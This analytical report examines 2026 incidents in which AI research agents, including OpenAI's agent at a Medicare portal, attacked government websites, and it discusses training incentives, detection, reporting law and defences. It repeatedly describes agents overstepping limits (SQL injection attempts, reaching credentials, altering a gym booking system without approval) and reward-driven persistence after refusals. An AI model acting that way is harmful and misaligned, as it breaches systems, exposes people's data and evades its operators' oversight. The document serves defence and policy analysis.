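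A little arithmetic shows how this could add up. Let p be the share of questions that a model can answer from pages that open normally, and w the chance that a workaround produces the answer when a site refuses. A model that stops at every refusal has an average score of p. A model that always tries a workaround averages

p + (1 − p) × w.

If p is 70% and w is 5% (invented values), the averages are 70% and 71.5%. Over a very large number of attempts, even this small difference can affect training. The difference grows as more sites refuse and disappears if workarounds never succeed.

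A penalty could remove the incentive to use workarounds, but only if the grader sees more than the answer, because it can't detect a workaround from the answer alone. If the grader catches a share d of the workarounds and deducts f marks for each, the average gain from a workaround falls from w to w − d × f. With w at 5% and a penalty of one full mark, the grader has to catch more than 5% of workarounds for them to lower the agent's score on average.

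An agent may try to break into a website even if hacking never succeeded during its training. In training, it may often get the answer by harmless persistence, such as looking for a second copy of a table or rewording a query. If this strengthens a general habit of trying something else, the habit can carry over to a case where the next thing to try is an attack. The model has already learned about attacks from its training text.

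In public records from November 2025, Cable and colleagues found what may have been agents simply looking up theme park statistics and Thai government data. On 6 March 2026, an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement statistics started with a direct request and tried more elaborate methods as each one failed. The attempts to exploit vulnerabilities came in May and June. The researchers consider this sequence consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but not proof of it.

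Other explanations fit the same dates. OpenAI may have introduced a more capable model in the spring, or given its agents harder questions about less accessible data. The researchers are also less sure that the November activity came from the same agents, and without it the progression is much shorter. Models are also trained in cybersecurity, where probing a server is correct, and they may do the same in other work. The missing safeguards on OpenAI's internal model don't explain why it tried to break in, though they help explain why nothing stopped it.

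The government cases differ from the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July during a cybersecurity test. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said that break-in happened because "the model wanted to do well on an exam", according to the news site Common Dreams. Agents in a hacking test are already working on hacking, so they may only have chosen the wrong target, whereas nothing in a question about school counsellors or medicine spending suggests hacking. The government cases did less damage, but they are better evidence that the behaviour can arise from ordinary work.

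Wildeford's "wanted" is shorthand and need not mean that the model has desires as a person does. A model trained to get high marks will act in many situations as though it wanted them, which is enough to predict some of its behaviour, including that it may keep trying after a refusal.

### What the public records leave out

Public records of requests can't confirm or rule out the training explanation, because they don't contain the agents' instructions or reasoning. The match with DeepSearchQA strongly suggests what the Education Department agents had to find, but not whether they were told to respect refusals, encouraged to be persistent, or neither. If an operator had told its agents to get the answer by any means, the operator would bear more of the blame and training less.

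The records are also incomplete, so seeing no successes in them doesn't mean there were none. Cable and colleagues acknowledge that agents could have succeeded through private requests or other routes that left no public trace. The Medicare case justifies this caution, because the one confirmed success came to light through OpenAI's review of its own records, while the public data mostly contained failures.

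Researchers can't calculate from the records how often agents behave this way, because they would need to know how many agents stopped when they were refused access, and an agent that stops leaves little to notice. OpenAI is better placed to calculate the rate. According to Information Age, the company found the Medicare incident in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

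The size of that review suggests that hostile behaviour is rare in any one run, though many runs may have had no internet access and so no chance to attack anyone. But if one run in a million included an attempted intrusion, a billion runs would still produce a thousand attempts.

### Whether an agent without hostile intent belongs in a threat model

Marles described the government's worry in terms of intent. He said the agent had climbed a fence, and "the point is it was unintended. It wasn't asked to." One could argue from this that such an agent doesn't belong in a threat model, because threat models are for adversaries and unwanted behaviour by someone's software is a defect for its developer to fix.

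The British Government Digital Service's definition of a threat does not depend on motive, and the Government Security Group's categories cover accidental threats as well as malicious ones. But those categories do not separate whether anybody wanted the intrusion from whether the actor looks for another way in after a refusal. An agent can look for another way in even when nobody wanted an intrusion.

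| Actor | Did anybody want the intrusion? | Does the actor look for another way in when refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Yes | Yes |
| Self-copying worm | Yes, its author | Only by methods its author built in |
| Analyst who publishes private data by mistake | No | No |
| Employee who gets around a rule to finish a job | No | Sometimes |
| Agent looking up a figure | No | Yes |

Accidents are the easiest of these to plan for. The Californian analyst who exposed the details of firearms permit holders did so by accident. Such mistakes happen wherever people are careless, and a second check before publication will catch many of them. An agent that tries something different after each failure is more likely than a careless person to find whatever weakness exists.

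A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that spread by exploiting vulnerabilities and guessing passwords. He did not intend any damage, but the worm copied itself onto the same machines so many times that thousands of them slowed down or stopped working. Security staff have planned for worms ever since.

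The comparison with the Morris worm is imperfect. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's machines and wrote the methods it used, so only the scale of the harm was unintended, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend its models' actions at all. Defenders can also block every copy of a worm once they have identified the few methods it uses, but an agent may use a different method at each site.

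These agents are closest in motive to a careless employee, such as someone who emails a confidential file to her home address to meet a deadline. She has nothing against her employer and breaks the rule because it is in the way of her work. Organisations include such people in their threat models, and they know that punishment alone will not stop them if following the rule makes the job impossible. But an employee usually has a valid login, a manager and some idea of why the rule exists, whereas an agent comes from outside, and the public body may not know which company runs it.

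The comparisons favour including the agent in the threat model. Doing so also has a practical use, because a threat model helps to decide which faults to repair first, and the agent's motive matters a great deal to that decision. It does not change the repair itself, since any one fault needs the same repair whether a thief, a worm or an agent exploits it.

The Government Digital Service's scoring method makes this clear. In the earlier example of a criminal after money, the payment service scored 1 and the statistics portal −2. For an agent whose whole task is to find one of the portal's figures, the reward might be 5, with the difficulty still at 2. The portal then scores

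5 − 2 = 3,

which puts it above the payment service. These ratings are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Dull public data is worth little to a thief and may be all that a research agent is looking for.

The reward also depends on how well the public form works. If the form returns the figure at once, the agent gains nothing by breaking in, and the score falls back to −2. If the form fails or rejects the query, the same portal becomes an attractive target. Few other actors are like this, since neither a thief nor an activist who wants publicity would be satisfied with a free copy of the published tables.

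Fear of prosecution restrains journalists, employees and many hackers, but has no direct effect on an agent. It can influence the company that runs the agent only if the company knows what its agents are doing, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion weeks after it happened. However, an agent looking for a statistic has no reason to demand a ransom or sell what it finds, so the expected harm from each successful intrusion is lower than with a criminal. That is a good reason to rank agents below criminals as a threat to a service that holds bank details.

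Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. This should prevent the same incident from happening there again, but it doesn't affect other companies' models, such as those that tried to get past the checks at the Environmental Protection Agency, or agents that customers run on the open internet. A public body can't check any of these in advance, so it makes sense to include them in its threat model.

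### The objection that these were crude failures

Most of the known attempts were basic and failed. The Canadian agency received only 13 hostile requests, and the Education Department found no effect on its systems. Automated scanners have sent websites similar probes for years, and well-built sites reject them without anyone noticing, so a few more from AI agents would be no reason to revise a threat model.

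The objection is largely right for sites that can withstand elementary attacks. Transluce's records contain no evidence that agents looking up statistics would defeat good defences. AI agents have shown much greater ability in tests where they were told to break into a network, but the agents in these records gave up early or moved on. An official who has recently tested a portal against injection has little reason to worry about the attempt on the Education Department.

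Whether a crude attack succeeds depends on the target as much as on the attacker. SQL injection is an old technique, but it was still the reported cause of the theft from Bulgaria's tax agency. The failed attempt on the Education Department is good evidence about that site's defences against one request, but we can infer little from it about hundreds of other sites that publish statistics, some of which nobody has maintained for years.

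The Medicare portal is also a counterexample, because its server carried out an outsider's instructions even though scanners had presumably been visiting it for as long as it had been online. Scanners check for known faults, and a report form built for one agency may have faults that no scanner checks for. The agent found a way in during a task about medicines, apparently within about an hour.

The same agent had just failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Several public bodies may publish figures on the same subject, so an agent that cannot get into one can try the next, and it is most likely to get into the least secure.

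## Noticing, attributing and reporting an intrusion by an agent

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal before dawn on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time. Services Australia received its first warning 83 days later, in an email from OpenAI. In November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened next. Information Age used them to compile a timeline.

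### From intrusion to announcement

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the fault and tells ASD | 88 |
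| About 18 September | Gallagher learns of the incident | 91 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

The dates for ASD and the minister come from the Prime Minister of Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the date of the agency's first contact with OpenAI, citing the *Guardian*.

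OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it should warn people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

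Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. The second complaint is only partly fair, because the mailbox exists for outsiders to report security faults, and staff checked it only once a day. But OpenAI's own model had already exploited this fault, and an email to that mailbox about a "security vulnerability" looks like any other outside tip. OpenAI should also have telephoned ASD or the agency's head of security.

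The agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but the agency didn't ask for details until 12 days later, a week after its own staff had confirmed the fault. By then some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

Nothing published suggests that Services Australia noticed the intrusion itself. After reading OpenAI's email, its staff spent two working days establishing that the fault existed, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had already been investigating an intruder. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He had an interest in crediting the email, but the documents support his view. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so analysts were presumably on duty when the agent got in. The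 portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but refusals alert staff only if an alarm has been set up.

OpenAI did not notice at the time either. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says that if such a well-resourced laboratory can't see what its agents are doing in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they have special monitoring.

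A victim that learns of an intrusion from the intruder's operator also depends on the operator's account of what happened. OpenAI had found no sign that its agent reached login details, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported that the agent had reached them. A stolen password can still work after the original fault is fixed, so an agency in this position should change every password the server held without waiting to find out which account is right.

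On 2 October OpenAI disclosed an intrusion at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Four days later Information Age reported that at least five federal and state websites were affected. Kwon said OpenAI knew of no others.

### Why agents are hard to notice and name

A web server receives very little information about whoever sends it a request. Its log typically records a network address, the time, the page or values requested, and a description that the sender can set to anything.

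Most requests from a research agent also look like research. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of the 899 requests in the public records were hostile. Suppose a filter caught all 13 but also flagged 5% of the other 886, or about 44. The share of real attacks among its alarms would be

13 ÷ (13 + 44) ≈ 23%.

If 10,000 requests from ordinary readers arrived in the same period, the filter would flag another 500 and the share would fall to about 2%. The 5% false alarm rate is invented, and a filter that looks only for well-known attack patterns would raise far fewer false alarms. But it would also miss an unusual request aimed at a fault found only in one agency's form.

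The network address may not identify the agent. OpenAI's agents often went through free page-fetching services, so the sites received the services' addresses. A public body that blocks such an address also blocks everyone else who uses the service. To find out who was behind a request, the body would have to ask the service, then the service's customer, then perhaps a cloud company, until it reached an AI company's account. Some of these organisations may be abroad or may delete their records after a few weeks. If a service kept its logs for 60 days, it would have deleted those covering the Medicare intrusion by the time OpenAI sent its email.

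Only the company running the agent is likely to have a full record of what the agent did, and even that company may have trouble searching its records. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

A wrong guess about who was responsible could itself do damage. When Albanese announced the breach, a reporter asked whether a foreign state was behind it. An unexplained intrusion into a government server before dawn looks much like espionage. If Services Australia had found the traffic in June without knowing its source, officials might have spent weeks suspecting a hostile government.

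### Labels for agents

One remedy is for agents to identify themselves. The simplest label is a line of text in each request that names the program and its operator. Many search engines' crawlers already include one, but anyone can copy the text. An operator can also publish the network addresses its agents use, so that a website can check requests against the list. Addresses are harder to fake, but this check doesn't work when the agent goes through someone else's service.

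A digital signature is stronger. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its systems use the secret key to sign parts of each request, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024.

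A valid signature on a request identifies the holder of the key, but it doesn't show what the agent is trying to do or who gave it the task. A missing signature shows even less, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Criminals will leave the signature out, and honest operators may be tempted to do the same if websites block every agent that identifies itself.

These limits are serious for a threat model that contains only criminals, but they matter less for unintended intrusions, where the operator has no wish to hide. If OpenAI's agent had signed its requests and Services Australia had noticed them, the agency could have called OpenAI the same day. However, the signature has to come from equipment the agent can't bypass. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying another route may find one that drops the signature, even though nobody intended to conceal it.

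Public bodies also have less freedom than shops to turn unlabelled visitors away. People are entitled to read official statistics without giving their names, and some use old browsers or screen readers, which a crude test may mistake for a bot. A reasonable compromise is to give signed agents faster service and limit everyone else's request rate. This would give operators a reason to sign while letting readers stay anonymous.

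### The review, the inquiry and the police

Albanese announced a task force on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Under the department's *Terms of Reference*, the task force was to assess whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. The review was to cover what AI companies should have to report, how government bodies should coordinate, how to strengthen their networks, and whether current offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

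On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check the basis for that view, or how the report accounts for an intrusion that the agency apparently never noticed. Services Australia and ASD also helped review their own response. The public would have had more reason to believe independent investigators, even if they had reached the same conclusions.

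OpenAI apologised at the end of September, saying that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. It promised its own Australian task force and offered to support the government's work with credits from a $1 billion fund, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

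At the inquiry on 6 October, Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it would too. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. Companies that expect a new law often say they welcome it, so their positions on its deadlines and penalties will be better evidence of their support.

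Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police. There is no public sign that the police opened an investigation. By November the *Guardian* had reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

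A prosecution would be difficult, probably because of how the law is worded. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of accessing restricted data only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. From what has been made public, no OpenAI employee intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, and the agent is not a person. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this gap in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

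### Developer, operator and site owner

Responsibility for an unintended intrusion could fall on the developer that trained the model, the operator that gave it a task, or the site owner that left the fault in place. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, which makes responsibility easier to assign than it will usually be.

The roles were separate in an Australian case from August. A private user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) says the user had not explicitly approved these actions and the agent could not reverse them. The user had only asked for a booking and could hardly have predicted what the agent would do. The developer could have made such behaviour less likely, but it didn't choose the task and may not have known about it. Making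 the operator solely responsible would therefore leave customers liable for faults they can't inspect. But if all the responsibility fell on developers, a user who told an agent to get the booking by any means would escape blame.

Kwon, whose company's agent had broken in, told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, and the government partly accepted it. It ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of Home Affairs also issued a mandatory direction to government bodies, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*.

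The website owner's fault does not excuse the intruder. Services Australia was responsible for a server that would carry out a stranger's instructions, whether or not anyone sent any. OpenAI was responsible for sending an agent onto the open internet without its usual safeguards and without anyone watching closely enough to stop it. OpenAI could also have prevented this incident more easily, by cutting the agent's internet access, as it has since done in the research environments concerned, whereas Services Australia would have had to find one unknown fault among all its ageing systems. But only repairing the website will protect it from the next agent, which may be run by somebody careless or hostile.

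### What an AI company has to report

Most existing reporting laws apply to the organisation that suffers an intrusion. They were written for intrusions by criminals, who will not report themselves.

In Australia, CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* explains the duties that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act places on owners and operators. They have to report serious cyber incidents affecting their own systems, within 12 hours in the worst cases. Federal agencies have to report significant incidents to ASD. If an intruder takes personal information, the organisation that held it may also have to notify the people concerned. None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia what its agent had done.

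The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents involved in cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". Until then, an AI company in OpenAI's position can decide how long to wait before reporting an incident.

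American federal law doesn't require whoever is responsible for unauthorised access to report it. Federal agencies must report incidents to CISA, and a 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report attacks on their own systems. California comes closer, requiring developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. But its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that read a statistics server's settings without hurting anyone.

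Official guidance asks for more than the law does. In May 2026 CISA, ASD and four other government agencies published a guide for organisations that develop or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. A company does not break the law simply by ignoring the guide, though the guide can influence what a court later regards as reasonable care.

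The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Medicare intrusion would be hard to fit into that list. A voluntary code of practice for these developers fits better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

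The Act also exempts research and testing on models before their release. OpenAI's agent was an internal model in training or evaluation, so the company could argue that the reporting duty didn't apply to it. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers make this argument about similar cases. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could settle how far the exemption reaches. Even if the duty applies, the Act requires the company to report to regulators but not to warn the website's owner, who can fix the fault.

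### Whether deterrence still works

A penalty can deter only someone who knows about it, wants to avoid it and can act differently. An agent does not meet these conditions, so the law has to deter the people and companies that build and run agents.

Companies do respond to pressure. Since its agents' intrusions became public, OpenAI has paid for the large review of its records and promised faster warnings. Kwon said the share of the company's computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". All of this comes from OpenAI, which may have worried more about customers and its reputation than about fines. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can work against such rich companies and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

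A heavier penalty can also discourage a company from reporting. Suppose that reporting an incident costs it r in fines and bad publicity, that concealment costs h if somebody finds out, and that the chance of this is d. If the company cares only about money, it will report when

r < d × h.

If r were $10 million and d were 5%, to take made-up figures, concealment would have to cost more than $200 million when discovered before reporting became the cheaper choice. Kwon's admission that the Medicare breach might never have come to light suggests that d can be very low. Employees at real companies might also leak the secret or refuse to keep it, which raises d, but a government can't rely on that.

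Two of the Australian recommendations could affect reporting in opposite ways. One is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, which would lower r. The other is to explore criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. If a company could be prosecuted under the new offence for an incident it had just reported, r would rise and the company would have more reason to keep quiet. Parliament could reduce the conflict by limiting how prosecutors may use a prompt report and by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

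A reporting duty also has little effect on a company that doesn't look for intrusions. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it searched its old records, and a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report. The "failure to prevent" offence could help, since a court might decide that reasonable steps include monitoring what agents do online. As proposed, though, it applies to developers, so it might miss a business that runs somebody else's model carelessly. It could also expose the developer of a freely downloadable model to charges over agents it cannot monitor.

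Deterrence is weakest against a person who runs such a model on their own computers and hides where the requests come from. A careless user may be equally hard to deter, because they may never learn that their agent broke in.

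## Defences, and whether AI helps defenders as much as intruders

Fines and reporting laws may make AI companies more careful, but they can't stop a request that has already reached a server. The public body running the server has to do that, usually without knowing who sent the request. Some defences don't need that knowledge. A server that shows a tax return only to its owner will refuse anyone else, whether a person or an AI agent. Other defences, such as tests meant to keep bots out, work only if they can distinguish one kind of visitor from another.

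### Defences that work against anyone

The most dependable defence is to check permission on the server at every request. Removing data that a service doesn't need, such as the names behind California's firearms dashboard, protects people even if that check fails. Archive and freedom-of-information laws require public bodies to keep many of their records, but those records can be stored where the public web server can't reach them.

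Retiring an old system, as Australia's government did with the Medicare portal, removes all its faults, including those nobody has found. The owner has to provide most of the money and staff for such defences. Closing a system can also take away a service that people used, so it works best when the same figures are available in a simpler form.

These defences still work when the threat model is wrong. An official who listed likely attackers in 2020 would have left out AI agents, but a server that did not carry out instructions from strangers would not have carried out an agent's either.

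### Defences that depend on recognising the visitor

Suppose a portal limits each network address to 100 requests a day. Someone trying a million record numbers in sequence from one address would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With 1,000 addresses, the same person would finish in 10 days.

Even a strict limit on requests does little against an attack that needs only a few. The injection attempt on the US Education Department was a single request among more than 200,000. A limit would have cut the load on the site, but that one request could still have got through.

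These limits also hinder lawful users. A researcher who wants 5,000 reports from the same portal would need 50 days to collect them. People in a university or public library often share a network address, so one heavy user can exhaust the allowance for the whole building. A journalist comparing every hospital in a country may need a program to collect the figures. If the site makes her register first, the body she is investigating can see what she is looking for.

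Bot checks are hardest on people with disabilities. A blind person can't solve a picture puzzle, and the audio version may be no use to someone who is also hard of hearing. Some checks rely on mouse movement, which can count against people who use only a keyboard or voice commands. If a check wrongly rejected one in 200 genuine visits, a modest hypothetical rate, a site with a million genuine visits a month would turn people away 5,000 times. A shop might accept that loss, but a benefits office has a duty to serve those people.

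Blocking can also backfire, as it did with the agent on the Medicare portal. A bot check in front of a weak server may push a persistent agent towards the weakness. Public bodies should therefore repair the server first and use limits mainly to keep a site running under heavy load.

### Giving programs a permitted way in

Public bodies can also remove a research agent's reason to break in by publishing the data as a bulk download or through a documented API. A bulk download provides the whole data set as a file, while an API lets programs request only the part they need. Either would also help researchers and journalists. The bulk download is safer, because an API has to process requests and can have faults of its own.

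The 2026 cases fit this reasoning but don't test it. The Education Department's site returned figures for one state at a time, and the agents seem to have needed figures for four. A single table covering all four might have been enough. But Australia's health department already published ready-made Medicare tables, and the agent still went to the portal. Perhaps the tables lacked the figure it needed, or the agent never found them.

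A public body could easily test the idea by counting hostile requests before and after it adds a download. It could also link to the download in the message it sends when it refuses a request, so that an agent looking for another route finds a permitted one.

### Patch deadlines and central scanning

National agencies can push many public bodies to repair known faults at once. American federal agencies work to deadlines. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a binding directive, BOD 26-04, which requires them to repair high-risk faults quickly and lets them defer the rest. ExecutiveGov lists four criteria for urgency:

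- whether the public can reach the system;
- whether the fault is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit;
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack;
- how much control a successful attacker would gain.

An agency must repair the most urgent faults within three days and check whether anyone has already exploited them. According to Inside Privacy, CISA linked the change partly to AI, which increases the number of faults people find and leaves less time to fix them.

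The directive requires less work than the three-day limit suggests. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of faults had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reports. Across organisations of all kinds, the share of faults in CISA's catalogue that were fully repaired fell from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. Those figures predate the directive and include organisations outside government, so they explain why CISA changed its approach but can't show whether the new one works.

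CISA's 2021 directive on exploited faults did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. AFCEA reports that state and local governments don't have to follow the new directive, though CISA "strongly encouraged" them to. Suppliers face more pressure, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

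CISA has also long offered state and local governments free scans of their internet-facing systems. Britain runs a similar service and has published repair times from before and after it began. Its Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of fault, alerts the owner and follows each case until the owner has dealt with it. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* gives these results for February 2026:

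| Type of fault | Median repair time before | Median repair time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-related | 50 days | 8 days | 84% |
| Other | 53 days | 32 days | 40% |

Domain faults affect the records that direct visitors to the right website. An attacker who exploits one can send people to a fake site, which is serious but different from breaking into a server. The 84% in the headline applies only to these faults.

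The press release also says that a domain fault could once "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months", but its notes say that repair time is measured from when the service alerts the owner. The repair times therefore exclude any time the fault existed before the alert. There is also no comparison with bodies outside the service, so something else may account for part of the improvement. Still, repair times for domain faults fell sharply, and a clear alert sent to the right person is a plausible cause.

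The service resolves about 400 confirmed faults a month, an average of one per public body every 15 months. Public bodies probably have more faults than that. Like CISA's catalogue, the service is unlikely to cover a mistake in a form that one agency built, such as the one on the Medicare portal.

### Protecting people who report faults

Outsiders sometimes find faults that scanners miss. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells them which systems they may test, what they must not do and where to send a report. It usually forbids them to copy more data than they need to prove the fault. In return, the organisation promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. A 2020 CISA directive required American federal civilian agencies to publish such a policy.

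The promise matters because computer-crime laws depend heavily on authorisation. If the owner has invited people to test a system within certain limits, it is hard to argue that someone who kept to those limits was unauthorised. In Missouri, a published policy might not have bound the prosecutor, but it would have made it much harder for the governor to call the journalist Josh Renaud a hacker.

A disclosure policy protects only people who report what they find. It would have done little for the Halifax teenager, who did not realise that he had downloaded private files. It also doesn't excuse an AI company whose agent breaks into a site while doing another task. The agent wasn't testing the site for the site's owner, and the company may report the fault months later, if at all.

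Reports also take staff time, and AI has increased their number. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the team behind cURL, a widely used free program for transferring data, told Michigan Public (2026) that his team was receiving even more reports than in 2025. Most now identified real errors, and about one in ten was a security vulnerability. In the first three months of 2026 the team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the previous two years. Services Australia, which checked its reporting mailbox once a day, would need more people to handle a similar rise.

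### Governments searching their own code

Public bodies can also run AI models on their own software before an outsider does. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to examine code the government had already published. They identified 407 weaknesses, some of which could have let an outsider bypass a login, expose data or run commands on a server. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

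The sessions cost £13,000 in model usage fees, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff salaries. One team passed each finding through six AI stages, in which later stages tested the results of earlier ones, and a person then checked every line. The AI produced possible faults far faster than people could confirm them. Staff had already dealt with some of the weaknesses in other ways.

The models could follow a fault from one service into another and connect it with the rules the service was meant to apply, which ordinary scanners can't do. This is promising for finding missing access checks. But the organisers found that process design mattered more than model choice, so buying access to the newest model is not enough.

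A larger British trial, Project Dromos, found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments and prompted new investment, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). The total may include the earlier 407. It averages about 72 per department, but a count of flaws is a poor measure of safety without their severity and the number repaired, and a department that searches harder will report more.

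American officials have released less detail. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to examine federal source code. The pilot had found multiple vulnerabilities, but the people who described it would not say how many or how serious they were. In June a US official said Mythos had also found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during a test, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

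An agent that searches for faults needs limits. The experiment on practice networks showed that agents can stray outside the permitted area, so a department that tests its portal with an agent could attack another department's portal by mistake. In a July notice prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents only the permissions they need, log what they do and have a person approve actions with serious consequences.

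Human approval also slows repairs. It makes sense before changing a live benefits system, where a bad repair could stop payments, but it means a department can't fix faults as fast as its AI finds them.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities, together known as PHP2Shell. The vulnerabilities could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

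An outside audit first raised one of the two flaws in 2024. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's security team could not agree on a fix. Every option risked breaking other software or slowing websites down, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

AI changed that by helping researchers show how an attack would work. A researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August, and the foundation then made the repair its top priority. Tredger (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, said people without AI had not been skilled enough to work out the attack.

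OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If several groups of defenders found them in one year, a criminal group with similar models might have done so too. This is a good reason to repair a known flaw even if nobody appears to have worked out how to exploit it yet.

The repair took 71 days from Calif's report, and the plan to keep the flaws secret failed just before the end. Rumours spread on social media on 19 October. Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack, and copies circulated after the company deleted it. The foundation said the software supplier Chainguard released products containing the fix early on 21 October, before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. The foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

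Amazon later found attempted attacks dating back to 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Cloudflare's chief executive said the company, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

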